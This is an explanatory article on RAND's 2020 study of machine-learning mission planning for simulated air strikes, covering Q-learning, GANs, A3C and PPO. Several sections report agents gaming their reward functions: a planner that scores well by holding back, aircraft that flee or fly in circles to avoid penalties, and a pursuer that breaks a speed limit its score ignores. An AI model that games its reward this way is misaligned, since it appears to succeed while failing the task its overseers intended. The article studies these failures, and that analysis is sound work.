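# Air Dominance Through Machine Learning: RAND's 2020 study of AI mission planning

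## How air strikes were planned, and why RAND tried machine learning

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), is a RAND Corporation report on whether neural networks can learn to plan air strikes against a surface-to-air missile (SAM) site in highly simplified simulations. Networks trained with one algorithm learned to plan well for a single aircraft, another algorithm failed in every run, and pairs of aircraft learned to cooperate only partly.

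RAND, a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, published the report on May 29, 2020. The seven authors are Li Ang Zhang, Jia Xu, Dara Gold, Jeff Hagen, Ajay Kochhar, Andrew Lohn and Osonde Osoba. They were concerned that China is challenging the control of the air on which American deterrence partly rests, and that the spread of machine learning makes this challenge worse. Their study was much narrower than its title suggests. They wanted to know whether software could take over some of the work of planning a mission, so that people could test more ideas in less time.

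### Planning a strike by hand

An air force usually attacks a well-defended target with a strike package, a group of aircraft with different jobs. Some carry weapons, and others protect the aircraft that do. For example, a jammer is an aircraft that shortens the range at which a surface-to-air missile (SAM) site can detect and engage others, and a decoy draws the attention of the site's operators. Mission planning means deciding how many aircraft of which types to send, where they should fly and when each should act.

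Planners working by hand follow roughly that order. They start with the target and whatever intelligence they have about the defenses around it. They pick a weapon and an aircraft to carry it, then add supporting aircraft until the package looks likely to survive. They draw a route in and out for each aircraft. Then they put all the routes on a single schedule, because a jammer that arrives ten minutes late can't protect the aircraft that needed it.

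Every step can force planners to redo earlier ones. If a route is too long for the fuel on board, the mission may need a different aircraft. If intelligence officers discover a SAM site the night before, the routes, the timing and the number of jammers can all change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the B-2 stealth bomber, for which some missions took many days and hundreds of people to plan. The B-2 is an extreme case, a small fleet of very expensive aircraft that fly very long missions, so this planning effort is better treated as an upper end than as typical.

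Ordinary planning is also slow. The US Air Force runs its campaigns from air operations centers, where large staffs plan, direct and assess the flying on a 72-hour cycle. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) examined why the centers find it hard to modernize. They found that the process was built on meetings and boards of experts and relied heavily on Microsoft Office, with data at several classification levels held on unconnected networks. Many of the information systems dated from about 2000, and the Air Force had cancelled the program meant to upgrade them.

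A good part of the delay that Lingel and colleagues describe is organizational, and even an algorithm that produced an excellent plan in seconds would not remove the meetings or connect the separate networks. It could speed up the middle of the process, where people propose a package, look for its weaknesses and start over. A staff could then offer its commander several courses of action, or candidate plans, instead of the one or two it now has time to work out.

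### Routes are the easier half

Computers already help with one part of this, route planning, which means choosing where an aircraft flies. It is an old problem with good solutions as long as nothing on the map changes. The standard example is A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968.

A* treats the map as a network of points. Moving from one point to the next has a cost, which can stand for distance, fuel, danger or some mixture of them. For each point n that it reaches, the algorithm computes

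f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always extends the route from the point with the lowest f. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete route that A* settles on is the cheapest one there is. That is a real guarantee, and a trained neural network offers nothing like it.

A*'s guarantee holds only for the costs the programmer wrote down. In a strike package, each aircraft can change how dangerous a route is for the others. An area that is deadly at noon may be passable at 12:05 because a jammer has moved into position, and whether the jammer can get there depends on its own route past the same defenses. A* therefore has no fixed map of danger to search.

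One can search over all the aircraft together, but the number of cases grows very fast with each aircraft added. On a map of 10,000 cells, one aircraft has 10,000 possible positions, two have 100 million joint positions, and four have 10 quadrillion. These counts leave out timing and the choice of how many aircraft to send. Search may still work, since there are many ways to prune the possibilities, but this growth explains the appeal of a method that learns roughly which actions tend to work without trying to list every case.

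### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of that kind. A program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

A child learning to ride a bicycle is a fair example of RL. The child is the *agent*. The *state* is the bicycle's speed, its lean, and the direction of its front wheel at a given moment. The child takes an *action*, such as steering left or pedaling harder, and the result, such as a few more meters covered or a grazed knee, is the *reward*. After enough attempts, the child has a habit that links each state to a sensible action, mostly without being able to explain it. That habit is the *policy*.

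In the RAND experiment the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in a description of the simulated situation and puts out an action. Training starts with those numbers set more or less at random, so the first missions are hopeless. After each batch of missions the algorithm nudges the numbers so that actions which led to better results than expected become more likely, and actions which led to worse results become less so. The aim is the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

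E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T the reward at the last, and E stands for the average over many missions. (Most versions also shrink later rewards a little, so that an early success counts for more than a late one.)

What the agent learns then depends on the reward function, the formula that scores outcomes. If a parent rewards a child for every second spent upright on a bicycle, the child may learn to sit still and hold on to a fence. For a strike mission, someone has to decide how many points a destroyed target is worth relative to a lost aircraft, and the agent will try to maximize the score even if it doesn't reflect what a commander would want.

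Training a network to imitate past missions would take thousands of examples, which don't exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defenses, compared with the volumes of data that machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of those missions succeeded. The record therefore contains few examples of what to avoid. An RL agent can learn from its own failures instead, and can generate as many as it needs if it has somewhere safe to fail.

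The study used AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling, which is a standard combat simulation tool of the US Department of Defense. The user describes the aircraft, the SAM sites and everything else in the scene, including their movement, sensors and weapons. AFSIM then simulates the encounter over time and calculates who detects whom, who fires and who survives. It simulates whole missions, with no person flying the aircraft. The researchers connected AFSIM to open-source machine learning software, but for speed they did most of the training in AFGYM, a much simpler imitation of AFSIM that they wrote themselves.

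### What games had and had not proved

The evidence that this might work came largely from games. DeepMind, an AI company in London, had shown by 2015 that one RL method could learn dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game with far too many positions to search exhaustively. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, then took on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each team can see only part of.

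Dota 2 is by far the closest of these to an air strike. Players with different abilities have to combine them at the right moment, against opponents whose positions they often have to guess. To learn the game, OpenAI's system played about 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. That is feasible when the game runs quickly on ordinary computers, but much less so when each trial needs a detailed military simulation.

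*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* contrasts these successes with two older ones from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both seemed at the time like the start of something larger, but they transferred poorly to practical work. Deep Blue was of little use for anything but chess. IBM took Watson into medicine, where a well-known project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston never reached routine use with patients.

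The two IBM systems worked differently from RL, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about RL in particular. The difference in simulators seems more worrying.

A policy trained in the AFSIM simulator will learn any errors in how AFSIM models radars or missiles. Programs that learn Go don't have this problem, because the game's rules are the same on a computer as on a board.

Parts of *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* were out of date by the time RAND published it. The report says, for instance, that humans still led at the strategy game StarCraft, which was true in 2018. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar program had beaten professional players at StarCraft II, and by that October the program ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. By May 2020 there were therefore somewhat better grounds for optimism about RL in games than the report gave,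 but not for optimism about transfer.

### The research questions

Zhang and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept, meant to help develop and evaluate new concepts of operations, which are outlines of how a force would fight. They hoped to use AI systems' ability to learn from replay on a large scale, generalize from experience and improve with repetition.

An experiment can test those hopes by answering narrower questions. Can an agent that starts with no tactics find a working plan from simulated missions alone? Does the policy still work when the laydown (the starting positions of the aircraft, SAM sites and targets) changes? Can aircraft with different jobs learn to help one another? A realistic mission would pit dozens of aircraft against dozens of SAMs, and nobody knew how the amount of computing needed would grow as simulations approached that size.

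### Who paid for the study

RAND funded the report itself. The money came from its independent research funds, according to the preface, and the acknowledgments also mention RAND Ventures, through which RAND funds work that no client has ordered. Because of the subject, readers often attribute the report to Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded center for studies and analyses.

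The report's number, RR-4311-RC, is consistent with RAND having supported the research itself. RAND has long used the letters at the end of a number to identify who supported the research, and the key that Porch (1970) printed in *Publications of the Economics Department, 1963-1970* defines "RC" as research supported by the RAND Corporation. That key is fifty years older than the report, but recent catalog records match it. The record for an "RC" report by Samaras, Oluwatola and colleagues lists no sponsoring division, while a Project AIR FORCE report by Boudreaux, Grossman and colleagues has a number ending in "AF".

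The study was independent in the sense that RAND chose the question, but defense money may have paid for some of it. RAND's standard notice for self-supported research, which appears for example on its page for McGee and d'Arc-Taylor (1986), *Guide to the RAND data facility*, lists three possible sources of funding: gifts from donors, fees from client work, and independent research and development funds that the Department of Defense provides.

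The link between "Air Dominance Through Machine Learning" and Project AIR FORCE is through people. Zhang and Hagen also worked on the study by Lingel and colleagues, and Lohn worked on the one by Boudreaux and colleagues. The division's managers around that time included Ted Harshberger, whom Defense & Aerospace Report introduced as its director, and Jim Chow, who ran its Force Modernization and Employment Program until he became director in September 2021 (RAND, 2021). Neither is an author, and any help they gave was as senior colleagues inside RAND, not as a paying client.

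Air Combat Command commissioned one of the division's two studies of AI for command and control, by Lingel and colleagues, and the division carried it out under an Air Force contract. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the other in 2019, and Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) published it as *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*.

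## The one-dimensional test: a fighter, a jammer and one missile site

Zhang and colleagues began with a problem simple enough to solve by hand. A fighter, a jammer and a SAM site lie on a straight line, and the fighter has to destroy the site and survive. The problem is a useful test because researchers can work out the right answer beforehand and recognize an odd plan as a mistake. In a large simulated battle, it is hard to tell whether an odd plan means the algorithm failed or found an idea that people had missed.

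### The geometry

The SAM can hit an aircraft up to 100 km away, while the fighter's weapon reaches only 80 km. A fighter that flies in alone has to cross 20 km under threat from the SAM before it can fire back, and in this simplified world it loses. The jammer can change that if it shortens the SAM's range in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that jamming cuts the SAM's range to 60 km. The fighter can then fire from 80 km away, 20 km outside the SAM's range. Any jammed range below 80 km would also work. If jamming cuts the range only to 90 km, the danger zone shrinks from 20 km to 10 km. The fighter still has to cross those 10 km before it can shoot, so it loses.

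Timing matters just as much. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the fighter starts 150 km from the site and covers 10 km a minute. It comes within the SAM's full range after five minutes, so the jamming has to be working by then. If the jammer needs six minutes to get into position, the fighter arrives a minute too early, but the same two aircraft win if the fighter sets off a minute later.

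The planner therefore has four things to learn from its simulated missions:

- A fighter without a jammer loses.
- The jammer has to take effect before the fighter comes within range.
- How long the fighter should wait depends on the laydown.
- If every available plan would fail, the best choice is to hold back.

The last of these is easy to overlook, and it turned out to complicate the results.

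### Q-learning

One way to learn such things is Q-learning, an RL algorithm that dates from 1989. It keeps an estimate, called Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action it compares the estimate with what happened and moves it part of the way toward the result. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on RL, gives the standard rule:

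Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

S is the situation, A is the action and R is the immediate reward. S′ is the next situation, and "max Q(S′, a)" is the estimated value of the best action available there. γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate.

Most of this machinery exists to deal with actions that pay off later. A chess player who gives up a pawn may only profit from it ten moves on, and the "max" term carries the value of that later position back to the earlier move. In the one-dimensional problem the planner makes a single decision, and then the mission runs to its end. There is no next decision, and the algorithm sets the value of a finished mission to zero. The "max" term drops out, which leaves

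Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the score of the whole mission.

For example, suppose a successful mission scores 1 and the current estimate for a plan is 0.2. If the planner tries the plan and it works, then with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. A second success raises it to 0.352. If the plan always works, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 tries and less than a hundredth after 44. If the plan works only some of the time, the estimate fluctuates around the plan's average score.

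So the error for any one plan in any one laydown falls quickly. In a simulation with no randomness, the planner could set α to 1 and learn the exact value in a single try. But with 100 possible starting positions for the fighter, 100 for the jammer and 100 plans to choose from, a table of Q values has a million entries. In a plain table, nothing the planner learns about a fighter at 150 km carries over to one at 151 km. A neural network can replace the table and estimate values for cases between those it was trained on, but then an update for one case also shifts the estimates for others, and training can become unstable.

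Q-learning can also get stuck in a way that relates to the fourth item in the list. Suppose that holding back scores 0, a lost fighter scores −1, and all estimates start at 0. The planner tries an attack, gets the timing wrong and loses the fighter, which lowers the estimate for that attack to −0.1. Holding back now has a higher estimate, so if the planner always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will never try that attack again in that laydown. Unless it finds a winning plan first, it will fail once with each of the other attacks and then always hold back. The usual remedy is to have it sometimes pick a random action. This keeps it learning, but it will fly some missions that its own estimates rate as worse than holding back.

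### Learning from 20,000 random plans

The second method was a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN. Mirza and Osindero (2014) introduced it in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they used it to draw handwritten digits and suggest tags for photographs. It consists of two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator takes a condition, such as "draw a 7", and some random numbers, and produces an image. The discriminator takes the same condition and an image, and estimates the probability that the image came from the real examples rather than the generator.

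For mission planning, the condition is the laydown and the generator's output is a plan. The discriminator rates how closely that plan resembles the successful examples. In Mirza and Osindero's notation, training looks for

min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|y)))]

Here y is the laydown, x an example plan for it, z the random numbers, G the generator, D the discriminator, and E an average over many cases. Training the discriminator raises the value of the expression, and training the generator lowers it. Suppose the discriminator gives real examples a probability of 0.9 and generated plans 0.1. Each of the two terms then equals log 0.9, and the total is about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can't tell its plans from the examples, both probabilities are 0.5 and the total falls to about −1.39.

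This suits planning in one respect, because a laydown often has several right answers. If the fighter can safely wait one minute, it can usually wait two. Mirza and Osindero pointed out that many problems have several right answers for one input. A photograph, for example, could carry any of a dozen tags. A planner can get several courses of action for the same laydown by feeding the generator different random numbers.

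The method needs examples, though, and there are hardly any real missions to learn from. Zhang and colleagues generated about 20,000 examples, each pairing a random laydown with a random plan, and a simulator can establish which plans work. Unlike in the usual form of RL, the trials all happen before training, so the network can't test plans of its own and learn from the results.

Twenty thousand random pairs of laydowns and plans are plenty for a problem this small. If three numbers are enough to describe a pair, 20,000 pairs cover the possibilities about as densely as a grid with 27 values for each number. With ten numbers, the same 20,000 pairs give fewer than three values each. Random plans would also succeed less often as missions became more complicated, because more things would have to go right at once. The approach might therefore work well in one dimension but be hopeless for a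 strike with a dozen aircraft.

I would expect the discriminator's idea of a good plan to cause trouble even earlier.

It rates resemblance, but a plan can closely resemble a successful one and still fail. In the earlier illustration, a fighter that waits 60 seconds survives and one that waits 50 doesn't, although the two plans look almost the same. Small differences matter less in handwritten digits, where a 7 with a slightly crooked stroke is still a 7.

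### Higher scores from holding back

Zhang and colleagues judged the trained planner by comparing its scores with those of a planner that picks plans at random. The trained planner's scores rose, but partly because it had learned to hold back in hard scenarios, so a higher score didn't always mean it had become better at using the jammer.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 missions, 60 are winnable and 40 are hopeless. A destroyed SAM site scores 1, a lost fighter scores −1, and holding back scores 0.

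| Planner | Sites destroyed | Fighters lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attacks, and wins half of the winnable missions | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Attacks equally well, but skips the hopeless missions | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Attacks only in the 20 easiest missions, and wins them all | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Never attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second planner scores 40 points more than the first but destroys no more sites. That is still an improvement, since any sensible commander would call off a hopeless attack. But a planner that never takes off gets the same score. The third planner has the best score, though it destroys fewer sites than either of the first two.

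Whether the third planner is the best depends on how many points destroying a SAM site earns. If it earns 5 instead of 1, the second planner scores 120 and the third only 100. This small example illustrates the warning in Zhang and colleagues' recommendations that reward functions have to capture risk and intent accurately.

An average score can't distinguish good judgment from excessive caution. A better test would split the missions into those that could have been won and those that couldn't, then count attacks, successes and losses in each group. This is easy in one dimension, because the geometry determines whether each laydown is winnable. The test would also be stricter than a comparison with random plans, which a planner can beat just by avoiding the worst mistakes.

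### A similar gap in a pursuit game

Osonde Osoba, one of the RAND study's seven authors, soon returned to conditional GANs with Shiva Navabi of the University of Southern California. In *A Generative Machine Learning Approach to Policy Optimization in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Navabi and Osoba (2020) used them to steer a pursuer, Blue, that tries to meet an evader, Red, at the end of a 20-step chase on a flat map. Halfway through, Red changes course to escape, and Blue can respond. Blue's speeds in the two halves cannot total more than 12.

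Blue makes two decisions here, so Navabi and Osoba trained two generators. They trained the one for the second half first, because the value of an opening move depends on how well Blue can play afterward. To rate each opening, they had that generator propose 30 continuations and averaged the final distances from Red. This average plays roughly the same role as the "max" term in Q-learning.

The researchers also gave each generator a quality score between 0 and 1 as an extra input, with higher scores for moves that brought Blue closer to Red. The generator could then learn from both good and bad examples, and after training a user could ask for a score near 1. Requesting higher scores produced better games, but the results matched the requests only loosely. Nearly half of the games scored below 0.8 when the researchers asked for 0.15 and 0.2 in the two halves. With requests of 0.55 and 0.6,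 the great majority scored above 0.8, much better than requested.

The training data came from 15,000 simulated games. Blue caught Red exactly in about 88 percent of them, so they were much better examples than random plans. The researchers trained the system 50 times, holding back a quarter of the games for testing. In every run, the system finished closer to Red on average than a randomized planner did. That planner was a weak baseline because it drew its speeds and angles from the overall statistics of the training games and ignored what Red was doing. The system also beat a version that had to choose its whole path at the start, which is better evidence that reacting to Red's turn helped.

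The system that came closest to Red also broke the speed limit most often, in 247 of 3,750 test games (6.6 percent), compared with 102 for the randomized planner and 46 for the version with a single decision. The quality score measured only the final distance and did not penalize speeding. Navabi and Osoba suggest that the larger number of networks and inputs may explain the violations, and they say further studies are needed.

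Their practical remedy is to rerun the generator until it produces a legal speed, which is reasonable because checking the limit only involves adding two numbers. Judging whether a strike planner was right to hold back requires knowing whether the mission could have been won, which is much harder to work out once the aircraft move in two dimensions instead of along a line.

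## The two-dimensional test: one algorithm failed and another worked

In the two-dimensional test, a fighter had to fly over a flat map to a target while avoiding a SAM site. The agent picked a new heading for the fighter at every step, whereas the planner in the one-dimensional test made one decision per mission.

A mistake can now show up long after the agent makes it. If a SAM hits the fighter at step 25, the turn that led to the hit may have come at step 10, and the final score doesn't show which turn it was.

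### AFGYM

AFSIM was too slow for training on this scale. Part of the difficulty was connecting it to the agent, since AFSIM is a C++ program and most machine learning software uses Python. Zhang and colleagues had to pass files between the simulator and the agent. Years later, Barber and Reinerman-Jones (2025), in *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment*, used a recently added link between AFSIM and Python but still ran into crashes and scattered documentation.

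Detailed simulation is also slow. According to *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), an article from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, training in simulators like AFSIM takes millions of simulated missions and sometimes months or years. On a single computer, a million missions would take almost two years if each took a minute to run, but 17 minutes if each took a millisecond.

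AFGYM is fast because its simulation is simple. The map is flat and the defenses never move. Every weapon has a fixed range and never fails within it. The agent also has perfect information, including the SAM site's location and the range of its missiles.

Under these rules, the SAM's range is a circle on the map, and the SAM hits any fighter that enters it and none that stays outside. If the target lies outside the circle, the shortest safe route is a straight line that just touches the circle, an arc along its edge, and another straight line to the target. A* would quickly find a route close to this. There was little doubt, then, that a computer could find good routes for a single fighter, but it was unclear whether an agent could learn to fly them by trial and error alone.

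### A3C: an actor and a critic

The first algorithm was A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor Critic), which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced at DeepMind in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It simultaneously trains an *actor*, the policy that gives each possible heading a probability, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation.

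The critic is there because a raw score is hard to interpret. A score of 0.5 is good news in a desperate position and bad news in an easy one. A3C therefore adjusts the actor according to the *advantage*, the amount by which things turned out better than the critic expected:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

V(s₀) is the critic's estimate at the start of a stretch of k steps, and V(sₖ) is its estimate at the end. The rewards for those steps are r₁ to rₖ, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Q-learning. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3, the fighter flies three steps without reward, and the estimate is then 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.3, or about 0.19, and the headings along that stretch become a little more likely. If a SAM instead destroys the fighter on the third step, the reward is −1, the advantage is about −1.28, and those headings become much less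 likely.

"Asynchronous" means that several copies of the agent fly in separate copies of the simulator and update one shared network without waiting for each other. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so their updates are less alike and training is steadier. Mnih and colleagues also added a small bonus for keeping the policy random, because otherwise it tended to settle too early on one mediocre action. A3C was a sensible first choice for the RAND team because it had beaten the best earlier results on Atari games in half the training time, on an ordinary multi-core processor.

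### Fleeing, then flying in circles

An untrained agent picks headings at random, and random headings near a SAM site tend to bring penalties. The agent received these penalties long before it had ever reached a target on the other side, so it learned to flee.

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for fleeing. The aircraft then flew in circles, neither approaching the SAM nor leaving the area.

Circling can be the highest-scoring choice for an agent that is still bad at attacking. Suppose reaching the target scores 1, losing the fighter scores −1, and circling until time runs out scores 0. An agent whose attacks succeed one time in ten averages −0.8 per attack. Attacking scores better than circling only when more than half the attacks succeed, but an agent that circles gets no practice at attacking. The one-dimensional planner could hold back for much the same reason.

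The obvious next step is to reward the aircraft for getting closer to its target, a technique called reward shaping. But the more such rewards the RAND team added, the closer they came to writing the rules by hand, and they had turned to RL hoping to find tactics that nobody had written down.

Rewarding an agent for approaching a goal can also make it circle. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a simulated bicycle from 1998, which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for moving toward a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward on every lap, and never arrived. The RAND aircraft circled to avoid two penalties rather than to collect a reward, but both agents scored well while performing the task badly.

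Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much such a bonus can harm learning. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a wall or in a line of deadly lava. When they rewarded it for each step toward the goal and did not penalize steps away, it failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs. The agent could earn about 2 points in total by stepping back and forth between two squares, roughly as much as by reaching the goal.

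There is a well-known repair, which replaces the simple bonus with

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before a step, s′ the situation after it, and Φ, the potential, is higher the closer the agent is to its goal. A step toward the goal earns a bonus and a step back costs about the same, so a full circle earns almost nothing. Mathematicians can prove that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It can still make learning worse, though. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar based Φ on the straight-line distance to the goal, 53 percent of early missions ended in the lava, compared with 23 percent without any bonus. (These figures are for the larger of the two fields of view they tested.)

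The cause is that Φ, which starts at −1, has to be 0 when a mission ends, whether at the goal or in the lava. Halfway to the goal, dying therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned 0.12. Over a whole mission, the total bonus is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but early in training the agent hasn't learned that.

Agents did much better when Φ used the length of the shortest *safe* path. They reached the goal in 93 percent of the final tests, compared with 76 percent without a bonus and 61 percent with the straight-line version. A SAM's circle is an obstacle like the lava, so I expect the same pattern there. But to compute the shortest safe path from every position, researchers have to solve the route planning problem before training starts, which is a stronger version of the RAND team's objection.

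### Saturated networks

The second problem was numerical. The A3C networks became saturated, meaning the numbers inside them grew so large that the output barely responded to the input. Once a network was saturated, changing the reward function would not have repaired it.

A common kind of artificial neuron computes tanh(x), which converts any number to one between −1 and 1. Training uses the slope of this function to adjust the neuron, and the slope is 0.42 at x = 1 but 0.00018 at x = 5, more than 2,000 times smaller. If one oversized update pushes x to 5 in many neurons, later updates can barely reduce it, and the network keeps choosing nearly the same action whatever the situation.

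Either problem can make an aircraft fly in pointless circles. If the researchers change the score, an agent that circles because circling scores best will change its behavior, but a saturated network will mostly carry on as before. The two problems may also make each other worse, since heavy penalties produce large advantages and therefore large updates.

Every A3C run collapsed by 3,000 iterations. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks could generalize, fewer than 5 percent of the tests succeeded.

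The team also tried curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones, here by first placing the aircraft near their targets. Suppose a fighter has to pass within 5 km of its target. If it starts 10 km away and flies straight in a random direction, it succeeds one time in six. From 100 km away, it succeeds about one time in 63. A curriculum therefore provides early successes, which the fleeing and circling aircraft had lacked. But it doesn't prevent oversized updates, and A3C still collapsed when trained this way.

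### PPO: limiting each update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) addresses the size of the updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, kept the actor, the critic and the advantage but changed what the actor maximizes:

L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

A is the advantage, and E is an average over the latest batch of experience. The ratio ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. A typical ε is 0.2.

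Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.20, and the turn worked out well, with an advantage of 2. Before the update, ρ is 1 and the term equals 2. Raising the probability to 0.24 makes ρ = 1.2 and the term 2.4. Raising it to 0.30 makes ρ = 1.5 and the unclipped product 3, but the clipped product is still 2.4 and the formula takes the smaller of the two, so raising the probability beyond 0.24 does not increase the term.

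Now suppose the turn worked out badly, with an advantage of −2. Cutting the probability to 0.16 raises the term from −2 to −1.6, and cutting it further doesn't raise the term any more. If the probability has instead risen to 0.30, the two products are −3 and −2.4. PPO uses the smaller one, −3, so the full penalty applies and pushes the probability back down. PPO therefore limits the gain from a large change that improves the term, but doesn't limit the penalty for a change that worsens it.

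In the original paper, PPO clips the probability ratio, not the advantage term as Zhang and colleagues write. Capping the advantage would limit how good or bad one result could look, but repeated updates on the same batch could still change the policy by any amount.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of one task that went very badly. For the RAND study their comparison on 49 Atari games is more relevant, because it included A2C, a version of A3C whose copies wait for each other. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games and A2C in one. (A third algorithm, ACER, won the other 18, and it beat PPO on final scores.)

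Changing the algorithm greatly improved the results of the RAND experiment. A network trained with PPO succeeded in 96 percent of 10,000 simulated missions with a single fighter. Between 5 and 10 percent of PPO training runs still collapsed, but this is only a nuisance while training takes little compute. Even at a 10 percent collapse rate, three independent runs would all collapse only once in a thousand attempts.

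### Why PPO can still collapse

Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't prevent one, and small changes add up. Ten updates that each cut a probability by a fifth take it from 50 percent to about 5 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO can still fail if the rewards are badly scaled or the critic's estimates are poor. In the experiments in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), one brief spike in the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, made PPO collapse permanently, while two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, stayed stable.

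Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found a more specific mechanism. They trained PPO agents for a long time on Atari games and simulated robots, and performance collapsed in three of six games and three of four robot tasks. As training went on, more and more neurons in the policy network died, meaning their output no longer varied with the situation. Eventually the network chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

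PPO clips each situation separately, which relies on an update for one situation having little effect on the others. This is roughly true in a healthy network, but a network with few working neurons represents different situations in nearly the same way, so an update for one also moves the probabilities for the others past their limits. When Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the inputs to the policy network's last hidden layer, the collapses disappeared in two of the Atari games.

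This resembles the saturation that the RAND team saw in A3C and could well explain their 5 to 10 percent. But the team trained different networks on a different task, and nobody has checked whether the explanation holds.

### What the 96 percent measures

With 10,000 missions, chance has little effect on the success rate. The standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points, so the network's true success rate in AFGYM almost certainly lies between 95.5 and 96.5 percent. Flying another 10,000 missions would add next to nothing.

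The main reason for doubt is the simulator, AFGYM, because all 10,000 missions had SAM sites in known places with exactly known ranges. A route that passes 1 km outside a SAM's estimated range counts as a complete success in AFGYM. If the real range is 2 km longer than the estimate, the same route takes the fighter within reach of the SAM's missiles. Discounting makes the problem worse because it makes earlier rewards worth slightly more, which gives the agent a reason to shorten its route by passing as close to the estimated range as it can.

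The network mostly learned to fly around the SAM rather than destroy it. The fighter's weapon outranged the SAM's in 35 percent of the scenarios, so it could have destroyed the site from a safe distance in those, but it destroyed both the SAM and the target in only 3 percent of all scenarios. It therefore destroyed both in fewer than one in eleven of the scenarios where it had the longer range. Going around is sensible for a lone fighter with one target. A commander who planned to send more aircraft through the same area might prefer to have the SAM site destroyed, and would need a reward function that rewarded destroying it.

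### Adding a decoy

Zhang and colleagues added a second aircraft, a decoy, which could help the fighter succeed in missions where it would fail alone. The pair succeeded 80 percent of the time when only the headings of the aircraft varied from mission to mission, but 18 percent of the time when their starting positions varied as well.

The 80 percent result shows that the agent could learn to coordinate two aircraft from a familiar starting point. The 18 percent result suggests that much of what it had learned was tied to that starting point. Varying the positions makes the problem far larger. If each map coordinate can take 20 values, two aircraft can start in 160,000 combinations of places, and for each one the agent has to work out when the decoy will draw the SAM's attention and where the fighter should be by then. More training or a different algorithm might have helped. The 18 percent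 result is hard to reconcile with the study's published takeaway that trained algorithms should cope "fairly easily" with changes in the number and locations of aircraft, which fits the single fighter much better than the pair.

### From AFGYM to AFSIM

The team finally moved the trained policy from AFGYM into AFSIM. As before, the network received a description of the situation and returned headings for the aircraft to fly. The transfer showed that a policy trained in the fast simulator could control aircraft in the standard military one.

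Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the policy worked there. They assumed that the success rate would carry over from AFGYM.

That is a lot to assume, because AFSIM models the sensors and weapons that AFGYM reduces to circles. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) write in *From Abstraction to Reality* that most methods for moving a trained system out of simulation fall short when conditions are complex and unforeseen. They describe a DARPA program that is testing the idea that training across many different simple simulators may transfer better than training in one realistic one. The RAND agent trained in a single simple simulator, so even if that idea is right, it gives little reason to expect this policy to transfer.

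Running 100 missions in AFSIM, rather than another 10,000, would have been enough to reveal any serious drop in the success rate. If the true rate there were still 96 percent, the estimate would have been within about 4 percentage points of it.

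## The authors' conclusions and what later work showed, 2020 to 2026

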